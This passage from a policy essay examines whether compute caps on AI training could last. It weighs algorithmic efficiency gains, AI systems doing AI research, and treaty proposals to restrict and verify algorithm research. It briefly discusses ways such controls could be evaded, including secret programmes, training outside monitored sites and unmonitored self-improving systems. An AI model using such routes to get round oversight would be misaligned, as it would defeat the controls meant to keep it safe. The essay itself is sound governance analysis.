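| Sparse attention | Compares each token with only some of the earlier ones | 4.8×–7× | Compute-dependent |
| Multi-query attention | Saves memory when the model runs | 1× | Compute-dependent |
| Rotary embeddings | Encode the position of each token | 1.7× | Compute-independent |
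| Layer normalization | Keeps the numbers inside the network in a stable range | 1.7× | Compute-independent |
| FlashAttention | Arranges calculations to suit the chip's memory | 1×, but 2×–4× faster | Compute-independent |

*How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025), an account of the study by one of its researchers, attributes perhaps 99% of the historical gain to compute-dependent advances. On a logarithmic scale, the estimates in the table give a share of 86% to 89%, close to the 91% that Gundlach and colleagues attribute to two scale-dependent innovations.

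The XLab team also trained two small versions of GPT-2, with about 50 million and 110 million parameters. Sparse attention and multi-query attention made the smaller model considerably less efficient but came close to breaking even in the larger one, as the team expected. The three compute-independent advances together gave a 3.5× gain in the smaller model but only 1.8× in the larger one, so their benefit may also depend on scale, shrinking as models grow. The team couldn't afford larger tests, and its experiments didn't cover mixture of experts or compare transformers with older designs. The evidence that the largest gains need scale therefore comes mainly from other researchers' papers.

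### Finding an idea and benefiting from it

Barnett's study and XLab's seem to conflict. Josephson writes that the largest advances needed large amounts of compute to develop and validate, while Barnett finds that researchers developed the transformer with very little. Sanderson and colleagues are more careful. They categorize advances by where they give their main benefits, and accept that researchers may first discover a compute-dependent advance in a small experiment. The transformer fits both studies because it took little compute to develop but helps far more in large runs.

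There is still some disagreement about how large an experiment must be for researchers to recognize a good idea. Josephson reports an objection from Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments. Davidson also points out that algorithmic progress hasn't slowed even though fewer runs are at the frontier. Josephson replies that a "small" experiment at a leading company may now use dozens or hundreds of H100s, far more than independent researchers can get.

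Even if Josephson is right, MIRI's and Aguirre's caps would both allow experiments of that size. A hundred H100s running at 40% of their rated speed perform about 10^23 FLOP in a month, which is a tenth of MIRI's cap and a ten-thousandth of Aguirre's. Both caps would also allow some runs above 10^23 FLOP, where Sanderson and colleagues expect mixture of experts to bring the greatest benefits.

A cap would prevent researchers from testing ideas that work only above it. Losing those ideas would do little to make the cap last longer, because they couldn't make a legal run more capable. The main exception is a technique that uses a large model to improve a smaller one, such as distillation. The stronger argument for caps is that the gains from techniques developers already have would stop growing once training runs stop growing.

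### Effort moves to efficiency

Critics of caps argue that researchers who can't use more compute will work harder to use what they have well. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, an analysis of what happens after a limit on training ends, casts doubt on this, because AI companies that could have made much faster progress on algorithms would probably have been doing so already.

A reader of *Cruxes for overhang* replied that a cap would change which improvements researchers look for. A company that expects to double its compute wants improvements that work in its next, larger run, while one that expects no increase for years has more reason to try radical ways of saving operations. The reader's example was less precise number formats, which researchers adopted gradually instead of going straight to the smallest that might work. Some radical methods might also work well in large runs. The post's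 author doubted that companies were neglecting such methods, but was open to evidence from people who worked at them.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) provides some indirect evidence. In August 2026, the company restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons. The following week, the chips allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59%. Allocations to other models rose enough to offset about 85% of that decline. This was one week at one company, and the restrictions covered particular models rather than all large runs. It still suggests that when companies can't use chips for one kind of research, they soon put them to another use. Under a cap, they would probably use many of those chips for experiments below the limit.

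If researchers paid more attention to efficiency, the cap would weaken faster while it was in force. Barnett also expects that strict caps could shift research toward innovations that take less compute to develop and are more useful for smaller systems.

### A jump when the cap ends

If governments then lifted the cap, developers could use their more efficient methods in far larger runs. On Ho and colleagues' capability scale, ten times more compute raises capability by about 0.39 units. Going from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP would therefore add about 1.2 units, or roughly two years of progress at the recent rate of 0.55 units a year. The jump would be larger if methods developed under the cap worked better in larger runs.

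Chips would probably improve in the meantime, too. A reader of *Against argument from overhang risk* imagined a three-year pause in which each of three new generations of chips was four times as good as the last. The same money would then buy 64 times as much compute.

AI Impacts thinks a jump would require either that the cap end suddenly or that developers evade it, and that developers could then catch up with where they would have been without it. They are unlikely to catch up completely, because they learn from each large run how to make the next one and use the income from new models to pay for it. AI Impacts looked for such jumps in other technologies and found none, but the closest comparison would be a technology whose main input was artificially limited for years, and there may not be one.

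The danger of a jump when a cap ends is a reason to raise the cap gradually rather than let it expire on a fixed date. It is a weaker objection to a cap that lasts until someone can show that larger systems are safe, because such a cap is not meant to end suddenly. But a treaty can collapse, and a country that secretly broke the cap could make the same jump alone.

### When AI does the research

Under a cap, developers could still run their existing models, which increasingly do AI research. According to Anthropic figures cited in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), AI completed 1% of the company's research and development with only high-level human supervision in March 2026 and 26% in August.

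By mid-August, AI agents at OpenAI were doing 3.1 days of work for every human workday. Researchers there were also running more experiments per person than at any time since January 2025, though the company had more compute too. People still set the priorities and stepped in during more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a regular test in which its models try to speed up the code for training a small AI model. The average speedup rose from about 3× in May 2025 to about 52× in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4×. This result is limited evidence about a compute cap, because faster code may still perform the same number of operations.

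Another of Anthropic's experiments is closer to the search for new methods. The company let AI agents design their own experiments on the open safety problem of how a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. In a week, two human researchers had closed about 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results. The agents closed 97% in 800 combined hours, using about $18,000 of compute. However, their method didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models. Advocates of caps hope that this problem will slow research.

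Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10^13 tokens a day, and that an AI model uses about 500,000 tokens to do a day's worth of human research. If models matched expert researchers and cost the same to run as today's models, the company could therefore run the equivalent of about 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten.

Even Aguirre's limit on inference might not prevent this. A model with 100 billion active parameters needs about 2 × 10^11 operations per token, so generating 10^13 tokens a day would take about 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s, which is below the limit of 10^20 FLOP/s.

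Whether so many researchers would speed up progress depends partly on how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Chan and colleagues measure this with the returns to research effort. If this number is above 1, better AI adds to the research workforce faster than the remaining problems get harder, and progress accelerates. Existing estimates for three fields of AI range from 1.2 to 1.9, but the uncertainty ranges for two of them extend well below 1.

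Chan and colleagues calculate that, with average values from those estimates and AI doing all the research, progress would become ten times faster in about 17 months. Efficiency would double nine times in that period, a gain of about 500×. At their starting rate of one doubling every four and a half months, the same gain would take more than three years. A cap with a 500-fold safety margin would fail in less than half the time expected at that rate.

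### Would experiments hold AI researchers back?

That calculation leaves out shortages of compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) distinguishes between the compute needed to run AI researchers, to carry out their experiments, and to train the resulting models. A cap on the size of training runs directly limits only the compute for training, though it also limits the size of any one experiment.

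Economists disagree about how much the need for compute to run experiments would hold research back. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, studied four leading AI companies from 2014 to 2024 and got opposite answers from two models. In their basic model, compute and labor are substitutes, so more researchers can make up for a lack of compute. In their other model, which accounts for the growing size of the best AI systems, compute and labor are complements, so extra researchers achieve little without extra compute.

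Chan and colleagues conclude from this work that AI research probably couldn't accelerate by itself if experiments had to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. A cap would stop those runs from growing, so full-size experiments would no longer need more compute each year. This could partly ease the shortage of compute that limits research today. But AI researchers might still come up with far more ideas than a company could test.

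Anthropic and Redwood Research also disagree about how much productivity gains speed up overall progress. Anthropic estimated that doubling the pace of progress would take roughly ten times the productivity gain it had observed. Staff had put their own gain at about 4×, which would imply that a gain of around 40× is needed. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on AI safety, guesses that about 5× would be enough.

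Chan and colleagues accept that with fixed compute, the returns to research would be lower than past estimates, because those estimates come from years when compute was growing fast. They also describe ways to work around a compute shortage, such as getting better at predicting the results of large runs from small ones, or finding improvements that need no experiments.

Epoch AI's Anson Ho expects compute to be a serious obstacle, but still gives about a 15% chance that automated research could improve software 100,000-fold in a year. Better training data may offer an easier route than better algorithms. If AI researchers can build tasks that teach a model more with the same number of operations, they may be able to make it more capable without larger runs.

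## Would research on better algorithms have to be restricted?

A compute cap that has to last for decades would probably need limits on research into better algorithms as well, but one that has to last only a few years might not if governments keep lowering it. MIRI would ban much of this research, while Aguirre would leave nearly all of it unrestricted. Restricting research is harder than restricting large training runs because much of the research can be done with a few chips. Research limits also raise problems of free speech and surveillance that a rule for big data centers mostly avoids.

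### MIRI's three reasons

Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is "normally a bad idea". They still argue for it because AI improves through both more computation and better algorithms, so a treaty that limits only computation would let AI keep improving through algorithms. They describe three ways continued research could undermine a cap.

Algorithms become steadily more efficient, by an estimated 3× a year. Regulators can anticipate this and lower the cap to match. But they would also have to monitor smaller and smaller clusters, and eventually an ordinary home computer would be enough to train a dangerous model.

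Progress can also come in jumps, as it did with the transformer. Scher and colleagues are particularly concerned about techniques that make fine-tuning or inference much more effective, because regulators might have little warning. Lowering the cap would come too late if someone had already used the technique.

Finally, an approach other than deep learning might need so little computation that no enforceable cap could stop it. The draft agreement therefore allows restrictions on research in other fields, such as brain-inspired AI, genetic algorithms and connectomics, which maps the connections between nerve cells.

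Lowering the compute cap works reasonably well against steady gains in efficiency, poorly against large jumps, and hardly at all against an alternative to deep learning. But the evidence for these dangers weakens in the same order. Researchers have measured steady gains many times but know of only a few large jumps, and nobody has shown that an alternative to deep learning could produce superintelligence. Someone who doubts the last two dangers could reasonably prefer to lower the cap and leave algorithm research unrestricted.

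### Aguirre's alternative

In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) considers it an advantage that the limit falls mainly on hardware, because governments would have to deal with only a few large companies and the rule wouldn't favor any particular way of developing software. Aguirre expects companies that can't build larger models to work on making smaller ones better and more specialized. That would be good for their customers, but some of this work would also weaken the cap.

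The one exception is a footnote in which Aguirre suggests forbidding some kinds of AI development outright, including systems that can improve themselves without human help. Such a rule could block what might become the fastest source of better algorithms without restricting human researchers.

In the Future of Life Institute's *Keep the Future Human (with Anthony Aguirre)*, a podcast interview about the essay, Aguirre also predicts that a capable model will need some minimum amount of computation. He doubts that anyone could match GPT-4 with a millionth of its training compute, or even a thousandth. If he is right, a cap near the current level would allow somewhat more powerful systems but prevent a runaway to superintelligence.

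The floor may be lower than that. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train, and gpt-oss-20b took roughly 3 × 10^23, about 1/65 as much. When it reasons at length, the smaller model scores within a point of GPT-4 on the MMLU exam. Reaching a thousandth of GPT-4's training compute would take another 15-fold efficiency gain, which is about two and a half years of progress at 3× a year or 14 months at 10×. But MMLU is only one exam, and GPT-4 may still be better at other things.

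### How long could a cap last without research limits?

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett concludes that governments would probably need some restrictions on research to restrain AI progress for more than a few months. This is true if restraining progress means stopping models from improving. Under a fixed compute cap, effective compute would grow by about a third in three months if algorithms improve 3× a year, and would almost triple at 60× a year, the highest rate Barnett cites.

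A cap meant to prevent superintelligence can allow some improvement in algorithms, as long as legal models stay below the dangerous level. If reaching that level with today's algorithms would take 1,000 times as much computation as the cap allows, a fixed cap would last about three years if algorithms became 10 times more efficient each year, or about six years if they became 3 times more efficient. Lowering the cap would add time, until the cap reached the amount of computation that people can do undetected.

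The lower a cap starts, the sooner it falls to a level that unmonitored chips can reach. Scher and colleagues estimate that the 16 H100s MIRI would leave unmonitored can perform about 5 × 10^23 FLOP in a year, half of MIRI's cap. If governments lowered the cap just fast enough to offset better algorithms, it would fall to that level in about eight months with algorithms improving 3× a year, or four months at 10×. Aguirre's cap would take nearly seven years at 3× or just over three at 10×, although it would permit much stronger models throughout. MIRI's plan has a larger safety margin at the start but less room for reductions, so it depends more on limiting research.

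Restrictions on research wouldn't have to stop progress completely. With the same 1,000-fold margin, a fixed cap would last ten years if restrictions slowed efficiency gains to 2× a year, and 20 years if they slowed them to 1.4×. Even an imperfectly enforced ban could be well worth having if gains were steady. It would be much less useful against a breakthrough, since one secret discovery could use up most of the margin.

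### What the draft agreement would ban

Scher and colleagues propose to restrict four kinds of research:

- Better ways to train general-purpose AI, if they would significantly raise capabilities toward superintelligence or dramatically reduce the compute needed.
- Methods for training a model on scattered chips outside monitored sites, or for getting around the compute thresholds.
- Advances in manufacturing AI chips.
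- Faster or more efficient designs for AI chips.

A Research Controls division, with a representative from each member country, would classify all such work as controlled or banned. Countries would have to monitor controlled research and let the division review it. They would have to prevent banned research and could not fund, host, supervise, teach or publish it. The division could redraw the categories as the field changed, but the United States or China could veto its changes.

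Research on specific applications would remain legal as long as it didn't advance general abilities. The draft's examples include medical diagnosis, drug discovery, climate modeling and robots for particular tasks.

The words "significantly" and "dramatically" are vague. None of the refinements to the transformer that Gundlach and colleagues tested seems dramatic by itself, but many small gains together could still make a cap less effective. In their commentary, Scher and colleagues say that the ban would have to cover *all* research that might make AI more capable or more efficient to train, which would include a large part of machine learning. The treaty text is narrower and might allow the steady gains to continue.

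It is also unclear how much work on training data the ban would cover. The draft's definition of frontier training methods includes choosing and generating data, so writing better exercises for a model could count as restricted research. Excluding data would leave a serious gap, since Patel and Han found that newer data had saved more compute than newer training recipes.

A reader of the report summed up the article on research as setting up a committee to decide what counts as research toward human-level AI, and then banning that research. A member of the MIRI team replied that they didn't yet have good answers about the details.

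### Checking people as well as chips

Inspectors could catch some banned research by comparing the code used in training runs above 10^22 FLOP with the draft's list of approved methods. An unfamiliar method would be evidence that someone had done restricted research.

Below 10^22 FLOP, though, nobody would check the code. Of the 36 innovations that Barnett catalogued, 24 each required less compute than that for all their published experiments combined. Scher and colleagues therefore propose monitoring researchers too, which they argue is feasible because so few people are important to algorithmic progress. The table gives their estimates.

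| Group | Approximate number |
|---|---|
| People critical to frontier AI development | Hundreds |
| Technical staff at top AI companies | 5,000 |
| People attending top AI conferences | 70,000 |
| Employees of the main AI hardware companies | 1 million |
| People with at least basic technical knowledge of AI | Millions or tens of millions |

The figure of 5,000 is a rough estimate. Six companies' papers and announcements credit 2,708 contributors to recent models, and the team allowed for companies that don't publish such lists. In a summary of the agreement, Scher and colleagues estimate that thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills.

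That figure is probably too low for a ban on algorithmic research. Few people have the experience with enormous clusters needed to train a frontier model, but finding a better algorithm may not require that experience. Eight people wrote the paper that introduced the transformer. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that an effort to develop an alternative to deep learning might involve only a few researchers and commonly available hardware.

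Each country would have an agency that kept in touch with researchers in neighboring fields, told them where the limits were and punished violations. Researchers who stumbled on a forbidden improvement would have a secure way to report it, so that the agency could keep it from spreading. For international checks, the draft suggests three main methods:

- American and Chinese officials would interview people who used to do restricted research or who now work in related areas.
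- Inspectors would keep track of where these people were employed.
- Auditors from both countries would work inside high-risk organizations, such as former AI laboratories.

Whistleblowers would get anonymous reporting channels, protection from retaliation, and asylum for themselves and their families. Nondisclosure agreements couldn't be used to silence them. If there was credible evidence of a secret project, a country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours of a decision by the executive council.

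Two provisions weaken these checks. A researcher's own government could sit in on the interview, which would discourage anyone from revealing a secret state program. And the council could order an inspection only by consensus, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own sites. Each country would still have its intelligence services, and a refusal would look suspicious, but it would fall well short of proving a violation.

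Scher (2025) identifies verification of a research ban as one of the plan's weak points in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk about an earlier version of the draft. Scher calls the list of methods a "kitchen sink approach" and isn't sure that it would work.

### Science, useful products and safety

The most immediate objection to a research ban is that it would sacrifice useful technology. Scher and colleagues hope that it would do negligible damage outside AI, even if it had to be fairly broad within the field. The small size of many scientific models offers some support for this. Aguirre notes that AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took only about 1/100,000 of GPT-4's training compute.

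But general methods also improve specialized tools. The limits on chips would also reach well beyond AI. Some processes used to make AI chips are used for smartphone chips too, so a ban on better manufacturing could slow progress in both. More efficient AI chips would save electricity, but MIRI would restrict them, partly because a data center that uses less power is easier to hide.

Defenders of a halt reply that people have barely begun to use the AI they already have. Aguirre quotes the economist Michael Webb, who thinks that models no larger than GPT-4 could drive 20 or 30 years of strong economic growth. But Webb assumes that developers would keep refining models of that size. Aguirre's plan would allow this work, while MIRI's would forbid much of it.

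Safety research is harder to handle because it overlaps with capabilities research. A technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably usually makes it more useful too. Interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a trained model, could show developers how to train one with less computation. Such work would be legal under the draft unless it fell into a restricted category, and the technical body could allow larger training runs for safety evaluations. Someone would still have to decide in each case whether a discovery was mainly about safety.

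A ban that slowed safety research could also last longer as a result. Scher and colleagues suggest ending the halt only after researchers have spent years solving problems of alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. One reader of their report objected that a ban would greatly slow this work, and thought researchers should study the most capable models they could still control and use them as assistants. Another reader replied that the treaty body could give a safety team more compute if independent experts agreed the team needed it.

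Scher and colleagues doubt that early human-level AI would be trustworthy enough to solve the problem, and think that building more capable systems to help would increase the danger. The disagreement is largely about whether safety researchers need increasingly capable models. If they can learn most of what they need from existing ones, a ban would hinder their work much less.

### Free speech in the United States

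The First Amendment makes it difficult for the US government to stop people from publishing ideas. Scher calls a ban on AI research "only a little crazy" because the government already restricts some other kinds of research. But Scher accepts that the ban might be unconstitutional.

In 1979, the US government sued the magazine *The Progressive* to stop it from publishing an article about how hydrogen bombs work. A district court blocked publication, but the government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information. No higher court decided whether the government can classify ideas that private citizens develop on their own.

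The government did worse in cases about encryption. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student, challenged a rule that required an export license to publish encryption code. He won in the district court and at first on appeal, but the appeals court withdrew its decision, so the case isn't strong precedent. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code, but left the government some room to regulate code because of what it can do. The Supreme Court heard none of these cases.

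MIRI's draft is hardest to defend where it forbids publishing and teaching. A rule against running certain experiments would be easier to defend, because it regulates conduct more than speech. But under that rule, researchers could still share untested ideas, and people in other countries could test them.

### Surveillance and government power

A research ban would require governments to track thousands of people who have done nothing wrong. Scher and colleagues recognize that governments could abuse this power. They propose safeguards such as transparency, narrow legal authority and control by several countries. They also argue that superintelligence is the greater threat to freedom, because between one and ten people might control it.

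*Isn't this handing too much power to governments?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that banning one more technology would add little to state power. Governments already ban chemical weapons, and nuclear arms treaties didn't lead to totalitarianism.

That comparison is only partly reassuring. Arms treaties mostly monitor weapons, materials and a limited number of sites, whereas a research ban would have to monitor what people do at their computers. The penalties could also be severe. A footnote in MIRI's draft suggests countries might consider treating a deliberate attempt to build superintelligence as a crime against humanity. A government that already persecutes its critics could also use the same agency to watch scientists it distrusts for other reasons.

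### Moving abroad, or leaving the work to AI

The draft would make it hard to divide forbidden work among member countries. If a company in one country employed a researcher in another who used chips in a third, all three countries would have to stop the project. But researchers could still move to a country outside the agreement and work there. To prevent this, Scher suggests borrowing from the methods that the US government uses to keep intelligence staff from defecting, which would seriously restrict people who now change jobs and countries freely.

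Governments might also run secret research programs. Barnett thinks it would be hard to recruit many top researchers without anyone noticing, but points out that countries may refuse to open classified programs to inspectors. Even a government that was obeying the restrictions would then struggle to prove it.

A ban would probably slow progress if it took away most of the best researchers' funding, colleagues and chips, even if some of them kept working in secret. In October 2025, tens of thousands of people signed a Future of Life Institute statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. Mindplex's *The misguided crusade against superintelligence* (2025) called the effort futile and potentially dangerous. Futility is a stronger objection to a permanent ban than to a temporary one.

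The most serious practical problem is that AI systems increasingly do the research. Interviews and employment records can't show what a model is working on. Scher and colleagues' 2025 draft agreement would let people keep running existing models, because they judged that those models weren't obviously capable enough to contribute much toward superintelligence. A year later, by Anthropic's figures, AI was doing about a quarter of the company's research and development with only high-level human supervision.

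Verification would then have to cover inference. AI companies already screen for users who seek help with biological weapons, and could screen for algorithm research in the same way. But that research looks much like ordinary programming, and nobody monitors a model that someone has downloaded and runs on private chips.

### Earlier attempts to restrict research

Scher and colleagues cite several precedents, including the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946. The Act made information about designing nuclear weapons and producing their fuel secret by default ("born secret"), even if a private citizen worked it out independently.

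Secrecy did not stop the Soviet Union from testing a nuclear bomb in 1949. Since then, nuclear weapons have been hard to acquire mainly because they require enriched uranium or plutonium, which takes large facilities to produce. This supports controlling AI chips more than controlling ideas. But even the cleverest bomb design needs several kilograms of nuclear material, whereas a better algorithm can greatly reduce the number of chips a developer needs. Hardware controls alone may therefore work less well for AI than for nuclear weapons.

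Cryptography is a closer match for algorithm research, because researchers needed only a computer or even pen and paper. The United States classified encryption as a munition until 1996 and placed secrecy orders on hundreds of cryptography patent applications. For years, American companies could sell only weaker encryption abroad. The ideas spread anyway. Two researchers published the principle of public-key cryptography in 1976, and in the 1990s a programmer released a strong encryption program free on the internet. By 2000, the government had dropped most of its restrictions.

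Businesses needed encryption, and the demand for better AI is far greater. But the encryption rules came from one government and mainly restricted exports, while MIRI envisages a worldwide agreement. AI researchers also need at least some chips to test their ideas.

The history of biology includes both restraint and cheating. In 1974, a group of scientists asked colleagues to pause some genetic engineering experiments, and the following year attendees at a conference at Asilomar in California agreed on safety rules. The pause reduced this research, but Soviet scientists continued it. The Soviet Union also signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which had no inspection system, and then secretly employed tens of thousands of people to develop biological weapons.

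The size of that program suggests that a large secret project might go unnoticed, although AI researchers publish more and have more contacts abroad than Soviet weapons scientists did. The program also shows why MIRI emphasizes whistleblowers so heavily, since Western governments learned a great deal about it from a senior scientist who defected in 1989.

Governments could also pay researchers to do other work. In 1994, an international center began funding peaceful work for former Soviet weapons scientists so that they wouldn't sell their skills to other countries. Paying 5,000 AI researchers $1 million a year each would cost $5 billion, which the governments of large countries could afford. Such payments wouldn't work for researchers who want to build superintelligence for reasons other than money.

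### Milder measures

Scher and colleagues suggest that countries could begin with limits on publication and funding, since most researchers want to obey the law and keep their jobs. Keeping new methods unpublished would slow their spread to smaller developers but do little to stop the company that discovered them from using them. Under a compute cap, the most efficient company determines how capable a legal model can be. If that company shared nothing, regulators would also find it harder to notice that the cap was becoming less effective.

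Limits on public funding would probably achieve less. From 2014 to 2017, the US government paused its funding for experiments that could make certain viruses more dangerous. The pause put pressure on laboratories because many of them depended on federal money, although they could legally continue without it. Private companies pay for most leading AI research, so a similar pause would mainly affect universities.

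Governments could instead limit the computation that a company uses for research. This avoids most of the free-speech problem, and inspectors could check compliance by monitoring chips. But the limit would have to be very low. Even a limit of 10^21 FLOP on each innovation's experiments would have allowed 7 of the 23 innovations on Barnett's list that matter most to a cap. One H100 can do that much computation in about 12 days, so a limit this low might bind large companies but not small groups.

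ControlAI's *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?* favors prohibiting superintelligence itself. It points out that a national ban on new data centers leaves companies free to move abroad or improve their algorithms. A direct prohibition would leave researchers with other aims unrestricted and wouldn't depend on any FLOP figure. It would be hard to know whether the prohibition applies to a model that nobody has trained yet, but it could still give courts a reason to stop a company that openly pursued superintelligence.

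Aguirre suggests a narrower option, a ban on systems that improve themselves. It would leave people free to study, publish and experiment, and it targets the kind of progress most likely to happen too fast for regulators to keep up. But companies already use AI throughout their research, so governments would have to decide how much human involvement was enough. They would also need to monitor inference, which MIRI's plan tries to avoid.

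People close to MIRI differ on whether to begin with smaller steps. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, advises against letting AI research continue while governments prepare to stop it later, because the danger may not become clearer in time. Barnett recommends measures that would keep open the option of stopping research later, such as tracking chips, reporting on AI capabilities and protecting whistleblowers. These measures cost much less than a ban and would be useful even if governments never banned any research. But if AI systems take over more of the research in the meantime, a later ban on human researchers will stop less of it.
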